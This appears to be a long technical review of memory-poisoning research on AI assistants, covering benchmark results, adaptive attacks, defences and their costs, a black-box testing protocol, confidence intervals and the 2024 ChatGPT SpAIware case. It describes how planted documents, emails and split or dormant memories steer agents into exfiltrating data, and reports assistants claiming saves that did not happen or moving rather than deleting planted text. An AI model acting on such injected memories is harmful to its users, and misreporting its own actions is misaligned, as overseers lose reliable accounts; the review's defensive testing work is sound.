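| Model | No defence | Short warning | Optimised instructions | Marked document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8% → 93.2% | 0.0% → 2.6% | 69.6% → 84.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6% → 90.4% | 1.2% → 15.2% | 4.6% → 4.8% |
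| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0% → 6.6% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6% → 98.8% | 6.2% → 64.6% | 4.8% → 3.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 89.4% → 96.6% | 0.4% → 25.2% | 78.8% → 67.4% |

(The paper's text gives DeepSeek's adaptive figure as 21.8%, but two of its tables give 25.2%, and the interval of ±3.8 points fits 25.2% better.)

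The adaptive attack raises Kimi's write rate from 6.2% to 64.6%, so a tester who uses only the original attack could wrongly conclude that the optimised instructions solve the problem. The short warning stopped every attack on Gemini but hardly affected GPT-5.4, so a vendor can't assume that a defence will work on its own model because it worked on a competitor's.

In several cells the adaptive attack did worse than the original. Against Claude with the short warning, the rate fell from 21.0% to 6.6%. A real attacker would use the better of the two, so the fair figure there is 21.0%. If *A* is the set of attacks a tester tried, the number to report is

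max over *a* in *A* of the write rate under *a*.

This is only a lower limit on what a determined attacker could achieve, because *A* never contains every attack.

Another test in the paper shows how loose that limit can be. In the main runs, the attack text came at the end of the document, and marking documents as untrusted kept Kimi's write rate below 5%. When the researchers moved the adaptive attack text elsewhere in the document, the write rate on 100 samples rose from 3% to as much as 61%. The search for adaptive attack text had improved the wording but had not tried other positions.

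For a fair comparison, the tester should tune the attack separately for each product and defence, with equal effort on each. Otherwise the product that most resembles the system used to develop the attack will look worse than the others. The tester should tune both the wording and the position of the attack text, run the final test on documents not used in the tuning, and report how many attempts the tuning took.

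### Whether legitimate saves still worked

The researchers tested two of the defences, the short warning and the optimised instructions, with 70 direct requests to remember something. Across the six models, the assistant called the memory tool in 99.9% of 840 attempts, and the saved text matched the request in 95.1%. Gemini had the lowest match rate, 87.1% with the short warning, mainly because it shortened entries too much.

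These requests cover only the easiest of the three situations for a legitimate save, because no document was open. The results don't show whether a user could still save the check-in time from a hotel's email, where an instruction to distrust documents is most likely to interfere with a save. The requests also didn't test whether the marking defence allows legitimate saves, because there was no document to mark as untrusted.

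### Other tests of vendors' models

Most other studies test several vendors' models in one shared set-up, which makes the models easier to compare but provides less evidence about the products. *From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash this way. Its attack uses ordinary conversation, rather than a document, to make the assistant store a preference for a risky tool.

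When the system saved the attacker's text directly, the write rates for the three models were 100%, 97.2% and 100%. When it summarised the conversation before saving, they fell to 63.9%, 61.1% and 63.9%. Summarising therefore made far more difference than changing vendor, which shifted the rate by less than 3 percentage points in either case. Once the preference was in memory, the assistant followed it every time.

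With a defence added, the attack's success rate differed between models, but the size of the differences depended on the toolkit used to build the agents. Xu and colleagues stored system rules separately from user preferences and told the model that the rules take priority. The attack still worked on Claude in 2.8% of cases with LangChain, a popular toolkit, and in 58.3% with LlamaIndex, a rival. It worked on Gemini in 63.9% of cases with LangChain and 100% with LlamaIndex, while the rate for GPT-5 mini stayed below 10% with both. As in the set-up swap, a model can look safe or unsafe depending on the software around it.

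An agent can also store an attack without acting on it. *Bad Memory* (2026) planted attacks in the memory files of two agents and ran ten trials of each combination. With Claude Opus 4.7, the attack persisted in 93.3% of trials but succeeded in only 18.3%. With GPT-5.2, it persisted in 23.3%. Yang and colleagues likewise found that a high retrieval rate can accompany a low use rate.

*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, in the same memory agent. All five kinds of manipulation it tried could work. One changed only the order in which the agent processed genuine stored experiences, and even this could change its later behaviour. Each model was scored only on questions it answered properly both without memory and with clean memory. The set of questions therefore differs between models, and the researchers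 warn against reading the scores as a direct safety ranking.

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) tested 29 model versions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in October. The attacker's document contains a false company rule that the agent must forward emails to an outside address. The user asks the agent to look up the company's rules and save them, and three sessions later asks it to draft an email. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models mostly didn't save the rule. Most of the OpenAI and Google models that saved it also followed it.

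Newer versions weren't steadily safer. GPT-5 sent data to the attacker in 1 of 10 runs and GPT-5.1 in all 10. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 sent nothing to the attacker in 40 runs each, but this is weak evidence of resistance because the user had asked only for a draft and these models hardly sent any emails. When Leong supplied the text and asked them to send it, GPT-5.4 leaked data in all 20 runs, GPT-5.6-sol in 5 of 20 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6 of 20.

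Faults in the test harness had also made models look more secure in earlier results than they were. A bug in the memory tool lowered the attack's success rate, and in one round of tests the document store didn't contain the malicious document. Testers can catch such faults by first running a known working attack on a model known to be vulnerable. If that attack fails, a low success rate against another model isn't evidence that the model is secure.

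## Benchmarks that compare memory designs

Several 2026 benchmarks keep the model fixed and change the agent or memory system around it. They mostly test open-source software, because researchers can log every stage and swap the parts, which they can't do with ChatGPT or Copilot. The results therefore don't rank vendors, but they do measure the effect of design choices that vendors also face, such as whether to load every memory into the context window or search for relevant ones.

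### Two agents running the same model

Dash and colleagues published MPBench, which has 3,240 attack cases, in June. They ran OpenClaw and Hermes with default settings and the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. In each case, the agent does a task using material that contains the attack, and a judge model checks whether the attacker's instruction is now in memory. If it is, the agent is asked a question on a related subject in a new session, and the judge checks whether the agent follows the instruction.

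The average write rate was 34.25% for OpenClaw and 66.67% for Hermes. Of the successful writes, 17.40% affected the later session on OpenClaw and 64.70% on Hermes. Multiplying the averages gives a rough rate for the whole attack:

OpenClaw: 0.3425 × 0.1740 ≈ 6%

Hermes: 0.6667 × 0.6470 ≈ 43%

A twofold gap in writes becomes roughly a sevenfold gap by the end.

This is only an approximation, because the attacks that get into memory most often aren't always the ones the agent acts on most often. On OpenClaw, commands that waited for the user's "yes" got into memory far more often than direct commands, but once stored, they affected only 13.79% of later sessions, compared with 44.23% for direct commands. Hermes's averages also include a sixth kind of attack that doesn't apply to OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack, then averaging over the five kinds both agents faced,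 gives 5.3% for OpenClaw and 44.0% for Hermes, an eightfold gap.

Both agents used the same model, so it can't explain this gap. Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to the agents' designs. Hermes has a looser policy on what to save, and it condenses its memory after only 2,200 characters, which a long document can easily trigger. It also copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a poisoned entry is always in the model's context. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model calls a search tool.

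OpenClaw may also miss genuine memories for the same reason, but MPBench doesn't test that. For email, Slack and web tasks, the researchers also pasted the malicious text, labelled as outside data, beside the user's request so the agent didn't have to fetch it.

An assessor can check which design a vendor's product resembles by planting a marker in its memory and asking about an unrelated subject. If the marker influences the answer, the product probably loads memories whether or not they are relevant.

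### Five memory systems over many tasks

MPBench uses one follow-up question, but a real user may give an assistant dozens of tasks after it stores a false memory. MemoryDojo, by Yang and colleagues, has 155 runs of 3 to 60 tasks, with each task in its own session. The malicious text appears once, in the result of a tool call. The agent then continues with ordinary tasks, and the memory system processes each session when it ends.

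The table shows results for GPT-5.6-Luna under an attack that the researchers tuned separately for each memory system. Each of these 93 runs contained only one type of task, such as banking or travel.

| System | What it keeps | Write rate | Later tasks that retrieved the attack | Later tasks affected | Runs affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes on each session | 97.9% | 93.4% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
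| Graphiti | A graph of people, things and relations | 100% | 30.6% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | A core memory that is always in context, plus searchable archives | 95.7% | 72.2% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | Short extracted facts | 77.4% | 71.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora | Facts linked to the original sessions | 98.9% | 92.8% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

The last two columns rank the systems differently. Letta had the largest share of affected tasks but came third for affected runs. Ten affected tasks may all fall in one run or be spread over ten, and only the measure of affected runs distinguishes these cases. Letta's failures were concentrated in fewer runs, probably because an instruction that reaches its core memory is present in every later task.

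The more useful measure depends on the harm. A single transfer to an attacker's bank account is serious, so a bank would care most about the share of runs. For a planted product preference, the number of affected tasks is more useful.

Graphiti had the highest write rate, but attacks on it had the least later effect. It stores the full text of each session, but its search returns only short facts about relations, which often leave the attack out. The low effect doesn't seem to be due to poor recall overall. In a separate test with long chat histories, Graphiti correctly answered 70.2% of questions about the genuine history, compared with 76.9% for A-MEM and 64.4% for Mem0.

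That test also changed the ranking. Yang and colleagues first mixed four types of work in each run, and Letta again had the highest share of affected tasks, at 14.3%. When they repeated the runs with about 48 harmless conversations already in memory, none of Letta's tasks were affected. The attack still got into Letta's memory in 96.0% of runs, but only 7.9% of later tasks retrieved it. The researchers suggest that the existing memories influenced what Letta moved into its core. Memora now had the highest share of affected tasks, at only 5.3%, but the attack succeeded at least once in 45.2% of its runs.

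A test on a fresh account can therefore mislead assessors about how a product behaves after months of use. They should repeat the test on an account with a long, ordinary history.

The results also depend on the model. When the researchers replaced Luna with GPT-5.4-mini, the share of affected tasks fell from 46.3% to 4.9% for Letta but rose from 29.8% to 48.7% for Memora. They had tuned the attack on Luna, so low figures for other models may partly reflect an attack poorly suited to those models. Graphiti had the lowest share with all four models tested, so its ranking is more convincing than the others'.

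Memory systems also differ in how easily an agent can remove an attack. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. The attack persisted in memory in 84.2% of cases and later caused the intended harm in 50.3%. It also gave the agent a general prompt to repair the poisoned memory, without naming the false content. The repair succeeded in 56.1% of poisoned cases, meaning that the false content was gone or harmless and every required genuine memory survived.

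Replacing an agent's built-in memory with another system changed the success rate of the whole attack by at most 16.1 percentage points, but changed the repair rate by up to 41.3 points. Two products could therefore be about equally easy to attack but differ widely in how easy they are to clean up afterwards. The 84.2% figure isn't comparable with MPBench's write rates, because some of Chen and colleagues' cases deliver the malicious content as a direct instruction to the agent.

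### An attack that waits for a sensitive subject

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested a slower attack, first described in May. A simulated assistant reads an email whose hidden instructions enter its memory. After 100 harmless sessions, the user mentions something private about their finances, health, legal affairs, taxes or identity. The attack succeeds if the assistant emails those details to the attacker.

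An automated search tuned the email for each subject, type of memory and defence on one practice case. The researchers then tested each email on four new cases, so each figure in the table comes from 20 tests.

| Memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0% |
| List of saved facts | 85% | 15% |
| Mem0 | 80% | 85% |
| Search over pieces of past chats | 85% | 80% |
| Recent history kept in context | 100% | 60% |

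The two models differ most with the list of saved facts, which works much like ChatGPT's saved memories. With Mem0, their results are about the same. A buyer therefore couldn't predict a product's result from either its type of memory or its model alone.

Small differences in the table mean very little. With 17 successes in 20 tests, the true rate could plausibly be from 64% to 95%, and that range is probably too narrow because the four tests on each subject used the same email. The order of the harmless conversations also mattered. When the researchers shuffled them 20 times for the memory that searches past chats, the success rate had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points.

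The emails tuned for GPT-5-mini were also tested unchanged on the larger GPT-5. The attack succeeded in 70% of tests with the search-based memory and in none with Mem0. The Mem0 result is weak evidence that GPT-5 with Mem0 is safe, since nobody had tuned an attack for that combination.

### The same abbreviations for different measurements

Anyone who copies figures from these papers into one table is likely to compare different measures. ASR usually stands for "attack success rate". RSR stands for "retrieval success rate" in two of the papers, but it measures retrieval in only one of them.

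| Term | Paper | What counts as a success | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | Dash and colleagues | The attacker's instruction is in memory | All attack cases |
| ASR | Yang and colleagues | The agent carries out the attacker's goal in the session where it reads the malicious text | All runs |
| ASR | Das and colleagues | The assistant emails private details to the attacker in a later session | All test attacks |
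| RSR | Dash and colleagues | The agent's later answer or action follows the instruction | Successful writes |
| RSR | Yang and colleagues | The malicious content appears among the retrieved memories | All later tasks, even if the write failed |

RSR measures use in MPBench and retrieval in MemoryDojo, so similar scores on the two benchmarks don't show that two assistants are equally vulnerable. Hermes has an RSR of 64.70% in MPBench, and Letta has an RSR of 64.88% in MemoryDojo when the attack isn't tuned. But Letta's agent carried out the attacker's goal in only 23.59% of the tasks in which it retrieved the attack.

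Even write rates are defined differently across papers. Yang and colleagues count a write if memory keeps only part of the attack's meaning, while Dash and colleagues require an entry with the same instruction. The looser rule may partly explain why most write rates in MemoryDojo are close to 100%. Before comparing figures, an assessor should relabel each one as a write, retrieval or use rate and note its denominator.

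### What filters miss

Dash and colleagues also tested four detectors made for ordinary prompt injection. PromptArmor, the best off-the-shelf detector, detected 84.44% of attacks with recognisable patterns, mostly explicit instructions, but only 42.50% of those written as ordinary facts or records of past work. It flagged 1% of harmless inputs. PromptArmor runs on the same Llama model that the researchers used to write the test cases, so its results might differ on attacks written by people.

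Retraining PIGuard, a smaller detector, on memory attacks raised its detection rate for the less obvious ones from 18.34% to 46.66%, so it still missed more than half of them. The share of harmless inputs it flagged also rose, from 0.33% to 5.33%.

Some attacks are hard to catch because no single memory looks harmful. In an example from *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), an attacker mentions over three conversations that a company has two deployment environments, that the new one is faster, and what its address is. Together, these statements can direct the agent to the attacker's server. Another kind of attack stays dormant until a particular task comes up, such as the month-end financial report.

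The researchers tested 1,227 cases on ten models. The table shows how often the agent gave the response the attacker wanted.

| Attack | No defence | Consistency check before writing | Retrieval weighted by source reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful memory | 45.37% | 4.77% | 43.70% |
| Split across several memories | 51.73% | 22.54% | 17.04% |
| Dormant until a certain task | 76.72% | 27.80% | 71.79% |

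The check before writing stopped about nine-tenths of the otherwise successful attacks that used a single memory, but only a little over half of those split across several. Weighting retrieval by source helped mainly against split attacks, probably because these often fail if the agent retrieves only some of the pieces.

A combination of defences reduced the overall rate from 62.55% to 10.70%. But Gao and colleagues fixed the test cases in advance, so an attacker who tuned the text against that combination might do better. If a vendor says it checks content before saving it, as Microsoft does for Copilot, a buyer should ask whether the vendor's tests included split and dormant attacks.

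The consistency check slightly lowered accuracy on tasks without an attack, from 94.40% to 93.71%. This suggests that the check does little harm to ordinary answers, but accuracy doesn't measure how often legitimate saves succeed.

### What defences cost in usefulness

*The Price of Safety* groups defences by whether they act before the agent stores a memory, when it retrieves one, or just before a memory affects a decision. Das and colleagues tested four defences that together cover all three stages, and measured how each affected seven kinds of harmless task. The table shows their results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the memory that searches past chats.

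| Defence | Attack success | Average task success | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | None |
| Store only the user's messages | 5% | 89% | Recalling the assistant's own suggestions: 95% to 25% |
| Save nothing after the assistant reads email | 5% | 71% | Recalling what came up in those sessions: 100% to 0% |
| Limit each stored piece to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | Replies that combine an email with earlier chats: 100% to 70% |
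| Block sending after contact with untrusted content | 0% | 71% | Replying to an email: 100% to 0% |

Saving nothing after reading email is close to the fixed rule that ranks highest for write gating. Only one attack in 20 still succeeded, but the assistant lost everything the user wanted it to remember from those sessions. The successful attack may not have involved memory, since one also succeeded against Gemini with no memory.

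An average of 71% hides the fact that some tasks stopped working altogether. Das and colleagues therefore also report the harmonic mean. For success rates *u*₁ to *u*₇ on the seven kinds of task, it is

*H* = 7 ÷ (1/*u*₁ + … + 1/*u*₇),

and they set it to 0 if any rate is 0. When the assistant stores only the user's messages, six rates are 100% and one is 25%, so the ordinary average is 89% but the harmonic mean is 70%. For the two defences with an average of 71%, it is 0.

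The best defence also depends on what people use the assistant for. The researchers found no public data on real use, so they weighted the tasks for several imagined users. For someone who mostly wants the assistant to recall past conversations, it keeps about 91% of its usefulness if it saves nothing after reading email, and 87% if it stores only the user's messages. The order reverses for someone who mostly handles email, at 72% and 90%. A single usefulness score in a vendor comparison would apply one weighting to every buyer, whatever they use the assistant for.

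The block on sending is the only one of the four with a proof. Once the assistant has read email, the software labels any new memory as untrusted. Retrieving such a memory makes the whole session untrusted, and the software then refuses to send anything from that session. This makes the attack impossible, because it needs to retrieve the malicious memory and send an email in the same session. The false memory is still there, though, so the 0% belongs under exfiltration hardening, not write gating.

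A defence that ignores untrusted sources can also block actions the user has allowed. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) tested agents that keep records of permissions in memory. Filtering by source reduced unauthorised actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate actions fell from 93.1% to 53.2%, and to 28% in finance. Rebuilding the memory reduced unauthorised actions in every area tested and lowered legitimate ones by at most one percentage point. However, the model that writes the memory had to process 1.2 to 3.0 times as much text, which might be too expensive for a vendor with hundreds of millions of users.

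## Black-box tests of the products people use

In a black-box test, the tester uses a live product through its ordinary app or website, without access to the system prompt, the model or the vendor's logs. Unlike a test harness, the live product includes whatever filters and classifiers the vendor is running that day. But the tester can't see why an attack failed, and usually has to run each attempt by hand.

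### A protocol for live tests

As in the scoring tests, the target memory is a harmless marker.

1. Before starting, write down the attacks, the number of attempts and what will count as a success.
2. Open new accounts for the test. Each product needs a test account and a control account that never receives a marker.
3. Record the plan, country, app or website, model, language, memory settings and date. Use the default settings for the main test, since most users do.
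4. Type a request to save a harmless fact, then check that the assistant recalls it in a new chat. If it doesn't, a failed attack on that account is no evidence of security.
5. Deliver the same attack to every product by the same routes, with the same question from the user.
6. Continue the conversation with a short, neutral reply, then wait for any background process to run. This gives delayed writes a chance to happen.
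7. Record the assistant's replies, the memory page and any export or audit record.
8. Open a new session and ask one question to which the marker is relevant and one to which it isn't. Don't mention the marker. Ask the control account the same questions.
9. Repeat with a new marker each time, alternating between products so that they all face the same days and hours.
10. Run the legitimate-save requests in the same three situations as for the gating score.
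11. Delete the memories, chats, test pages and connector permissions. Check that the markers are gone, then close the accounts.

For web pages, each attempt also needs its own address. In a test on 10 and 11 June 2026, Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* gave each assistant a secret address that no other page linked to, so every visit in the server's log could be traced to one assistant. Without such a log, an assistant that never opened the page would look as if it had resisted the attack. The product may also reuse an old cached copy of a page. To reduce this risk, *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (Yang, Na and Choi, 2026) changed the address slightly for each attempt in its live tests of ChatGPT.

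Some products lack some of the routes. Microsoft's list of assistants that a link can open with a prefilled prompt includes Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok, but not Gemini. If a product lacks a route, the tester should mark that route as absent and leave it out of any total that compares the products.

The control account matters most when the assistant might have given the same answer without the false memory, such as recommending a well-known shop that the memory promotes. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), a framework for auditing agents in the laboratory, addresses this by running every trial in a fresh session and changing only the contents of memory. A black-box tester can't edit memory that precisely, but can approximate this method by asking both accounts the same question at about the same time.

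Reusing a test account saves time but lets earlier attempts affect later ones. For example, the assistant may have saved a note that the user tests prompt injection, or an old marker may still be in memory. Using a new account for each attempt is safest. If that isn't practical, the tester should clear the memory between attempts and run the attacks in a random order.

### Why one observation isn't enough

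An assistant may claim to have saved something when it hasn't, or save something without mentioning it. The memory page may be incomplete, and an export may arrive days later or omit inferred details. Later behaviour is the best evidence of harm, but a saved memory may stay unused for many conversations. The tester therefore needs to combine evidence from the assistant's statements, the memory page, the export and later behaviour.

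| Assistant's reply | Memory page | New chat | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it saved the marker | Marker present | Uses the marker | The write succeeded and the memory affects answers |
| Doesn't mention saving | Marker present | Doesn't use the marker | A silent write that the product didn't retrieve, or that the model ignored |
| Says it saved the marker | Marker absent | Doesn't use the marker | A false claim, a delayed write or a memory not yet retrieved |
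| Doesn't mention saving | Marker absent | Uses the marker | A hidden memory, or a search of past chats |
| Warns about the document | Marker present | Either | The warning didn't prevent the write |

An export or audit record can help with the unclear cases. If the marker turns up in a new chat but not on the memory page, the tester can also switch off the use of past chats, where the product allows it, and ask again. If the marker no longer appears, the assistant was probably drawing on the old conversation rather than a separate saved memory. The user is exposed either way, but the vendor would need to fix a different part of the product in each case.

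Agents that keep their memory in files show why a refusal isn't enough. In *Bad Memory*, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed a planted rule to always recommend a certain credit card. It ignored the rule and told the user that it looked like a prompt injection, but left the deletion to the user, so the rule was still there in later sessions. GPT-5.2 moved planted text to a different file, so a tester who checked only the original file would have concluded that the agent had deleted it.

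### The live-website check in *Hidden in Memory*

Pulipaka and colleagues tried their memory attack by hand on four vendors' websites. For each model, they used 25 pairs of documents and false memories that had already succeeded in the laboratory, to check whether the results depended on mistakes in their imitation of the products, particularly in how it presented uploaded documents. If the imitation was accurate, nearly all of these attacks should have worked again.

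| Product and model | Behaviour goals | Agent-action goals | Total | 95% interval for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, GPT-5.4 Thinking | 12 of 13 | 12 of 12 | 24 of 25 (96%) | 80–99% |
| Claude, Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 19 | 6 of 6 | 24 of 25 (96%) | 80–99% |
| Kimi, K2.6 | 12 of 13 | 10 of 12 | 22 of 25 (88%) | 70–96% |
| Gemini, 3.1 Pro Preview | 10 of 13 | 6 of 12 | 16 of 25 (64%) | 45–80% |

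These are not the vendors' write rates, because the researchers left out every attack that had failed in the laboratory. Suppose a share *h* of all attacks succeeds in the harness. Of those, a share *a* also succeeds on the website, and of the attacks that failed in the harness, a share *b* succeeds on the website. The live write rate is then

*h* × *a* + (1 − *h*) × *b*.

The website check measures only *a*. For agent-action goals on ChatGPT, *h* was 97% and *a* was 100% (12 out of 12). If both figures are accurate, the live rate is at least 97%, whatever the value of *b*. For Claude, *a* was also 100% (6 out of 6), but *h* was only 6.5%, so the live rate could be anywhere from 6.5% to 100%, depending on how many of the other attacks would have worked on the website.

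ChatGPT and Claude also had different mixes of goals, so their equal totals don't mean that they are equally easy to poison. Claude's sample had only six agent-action goals, compared with twelve for each of the others, probably because Claude had saved so few of them in the laboratory.

As a check of the harness, the results are fairly reassuring for ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi, since many of these attacks would have failed on the websites if the harness had been too easy to attack. The check couldn't show whether the harness was too hard to attack, because the researchers didn't retry the attacks that had failed in it. Retrying a random sample of all the attacks would have tested for both errors.

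Gemini's results are harder to interpret because it behaved inconsistently. In several runs it said it couldn't form memories, although personalisation and memory were on. In others it said it had saved a memory, but none was visible. Pulipaka and colleagues think this inconsistency probably explains why Gemini differed more from the laboratory results than the other products did. Some of Gemini's apparent resistance may therefore have been a malfunction, and it could disappear if Google made memory more reliable.

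The figure of 16 of 25 could also be too low because of the invisible saves. Jarin and colleagues found Gemini's memory page empty even though the assistant could still recall some personal details. Asking about each missing memory in a new chat would have helped show whether Gemini had stored it somewhere else.

### Intervals for small tests

A result of 12 out of 12 looks conclusive, but a product that saves the attacker's content 80% of the time would produce it about once in 15 tests. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The usual formula,

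*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the observed success rate and *n* the number of attempts, doesn't work here. With *p* = 1 it gives 100% plus or minus zero, as if twelve attempts had removed all doubt. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small tests with known true rates. Even with 100 attempts, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

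[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*),

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. When every attempt succeeds, the lower end simplifies to *n* ÷ (*n* + *z*²). For ChatGPT's 12 out of 12 that is 12 ÷ 15.84, so the interval is about 76% to 100%. For Gemini's 6 out of 12, the interval is about 25% to 75%.

A test with no successes in 25 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of about 11%, by the same calculation as for clean gating tests. The upper end of the Wilson interval is slightly higher, at 13%, because the interval allows for error in both directions. Ruling out a rate above 1% with the simpler calculation would take about 300 attempts without a success.

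To compare two products, it's better to calculate an interval for the difference between them than to check whether their separate intervals overlap. In the website check, the interval for ChatGPT's total minus Gemini's, calculated with a method based on Wilson intervals, was 10 to 52 percentage points. That difference is probably real for these selected attacks, although it doesn't show which product is safer in general. The interval for ChatGPT's total minus Kimi's ran from -9 to 26 points, so the check doesn't establish a difference between those two.

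Detecting differences between products takes far more than 25 attempts on each. If the true rates are 60% and 80%, a tester needs about 80 independent attempts on each product for an 80% chance of finding the difference. If the rates are 50% and 60%, the tester needs nearly 400 on each. A small team testing by hand can identify a very weak product, but it can't reliably rank several similar ones.

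### Why repeats of one attack aren't independent

All these calculations assume that each attempt is an independent sample of the attacks a product might face. Running one attack text 50 times doesn't meet this assumption. It measures how consistently the product responds to that text, but gives little evidence of how the product would respond to another attacker's wording.

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, measured how much an attack's wording affects its success. They studied a data leak rather than a memory write, using GPT-4o in their own test harness. They wrote five versions of one attack and ran each ten times. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100% across the versions, with an average of 52% and a standard deviation of 45 percentage points.

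A standard correction for grouped data shows how much information those 50 runs contain. If each version has *m* runs and the results within a version have correlation *ρ*, the effective number of independent attempts is

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*).

The spread between versions implies a *ρ* of roughly 0.8, so the 50 runs give about as much information as six independent attempts (50 ÷ 8.2). Treating all 50 as independent gives an interval of 39% to 65%, while using six gives about 19% to 81%. Five versions are too few for precise figures, but the wider interval is much more realistic. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the usual correction for grouped data performs badly in small tests, and that only a Bayesian model of the groups gave accurate intervals.

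Rahman and Kim estimated that an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once rose to 82% if they tried two randomly chosen versions and 96% if they tried three.

Results can also change between identical runs. Two runs of the same GPT-4o test produced 51 and 64 successes out of 160, or 32% and 40%. An interval calculated from either run alone doesn't account for any differences between days or servers.

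The 25 website attempts per product in *Hidden in Memory* used different documents and false memories but the same general attack wording. They are good evidence that the wording worked across many subjects. But a vendor could reduce the success rate to zero by blocking that wording, without doing much to stop attacks worded differently. A tester limited to 60 attempts will usually learn more from running 20 different attacks three times each than from running three attacks 20 times each.

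### Other live tests

Most other live tests from 2025 and 2026 cover a single vendor or measure something other than memory writes. Their results can also depend heavily on the choice of attack. Yang, Na and Choi tested whether a web page could redirect ChatGPT from the user's task to the attacker's. Their technique succeeded in 121 of 168 attempts (72%), while an older one succeeded in 4 of 136 (3%). A comparison could report either figure as ChatGPT's vulnerability to prompt injection.

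In a separate demonstration, the researchers placed a fictitious person's birthday in ChatGPT's context and got the assistant to send it to their server. The server's log recorded the request, which is stronger evidence than the assistant's own account.

Rahman and Kim gave ChatGPT a made-up secret, asked it to summarise pages containing their attacks, and checked whether the secret appeared in the reply. It never did in 48 valid attempts, so the true success rate for those attacks was probably below 7.4%. Some of the same attacks had succeeded every time on GPT-4o through OpenAI's API.

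They list five possible reasons for the difference. The product may have used another model, cleaned the web pages, run an injection classifier or had a stricter system prompt. The fifth is that the test didn't include a connector, and leaks in the reply may be the easiest kind to filter. An outsider can't tell which reason is correct, so it's hard to predict whether the product would also resist a leak by email or a memory write.

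Search Engine World's test covered the most vendors, with twelve assistants tested in their consumer apps. One obeyed a hidden instruction and three warned the user. The hidden text was openly worded as an instruction, so the test measured only minimum resistance, and passing it is little evidence of resistance to subtler attacks. The test also didn't cover memory.

Atta, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)*, ran a larger comparison, with 1,700 cases on what they call five major platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3 and Mixtral. ChatGPT blocked 84.94% of the attacks, while nearly half succeeded on Llama 3 and Mixtral. The comparison is of limited use here because Llama 3 and Mixtral are open models, not products, and because the total combines attacks on tools, roles, memory and document stores, so it can't be converted into a write rate.

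### Who is allowed to test

Companies' terms of service can make even a harmless test risky. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) found that leading AI companies' terms prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. Researchers feared losing their accounts or being sued. Terms change, so testers should read and save the current version for each product. They should also check for limits on automated use and on accounts per person, since either can make large samples harder to collect.

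A safe harbour is a promise of legal protection for people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. It may cover only certain products or types of flaw, and automated systems may still suspend the tester's account. Suspensions can also distort a comparison, because if one vendor closes the test accounts after ten attempts and another allows a hundred, the tester will know much less about the first. The report should list the suspension as an outcome rather than leave out the missing attempts.

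A vendor's permission covers only what the vendor controls. A tester who uses a company workspace also needs the company's consent, and an email test should use mailboxes that the tester owns. Rahman and Kim used their own account, an invented secret and a destination they controlled. Someone else's assistant might read the test pages. Secret addresses and harmless markers reduce that risk, and the tester should take the pages down afterwards.

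If an attack works, the tester should normally tell the vendor privately and allow time for a fix before publishing details that others could reuse. Pulipaka and colleagues looked for support channels at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to share their findings. Rahman and Kim concluded that their ChatGPT result didn't require disclosure, because the product had resisted the attack. A tester can therefore publish one product's successful defense immediately but may have to hold back a competitor's failure for months, and by then the vendor may have fixed it. A fair comparison presents both results together, with the original test dates and a note of any fixes.

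These limits favour vendors' own staff, contracted testers and researchers with legal support. An independent tester can still run useful tests with their own accounts and harmless markers, but may be limited to a few dozen attempts per product.

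## Vulnerability reports and observed campaigns

Most public reports of memory poisoning in live products come from security researchers who found a working attack, told the vendor and later published the details. Such a report shows that a particular product was vulnerable on a particular date. It rarely shows how often the attack works, and a product with no reports may have had fewer people testing it.

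### ChatGPT in 2024

In May 2024, Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that a web page could plant false memories in ChatGPT. OpenAI closed the ticket as a model safety issue, not a security concern. A month later, Rehberger sent a demonstration of data theft, which he describes in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. After reading one web page, ChatGPT saved an instruction to keep loading an image from his server in later chats. It put the user's messages and its own replies in the image's address, which sent them to Rehberger.

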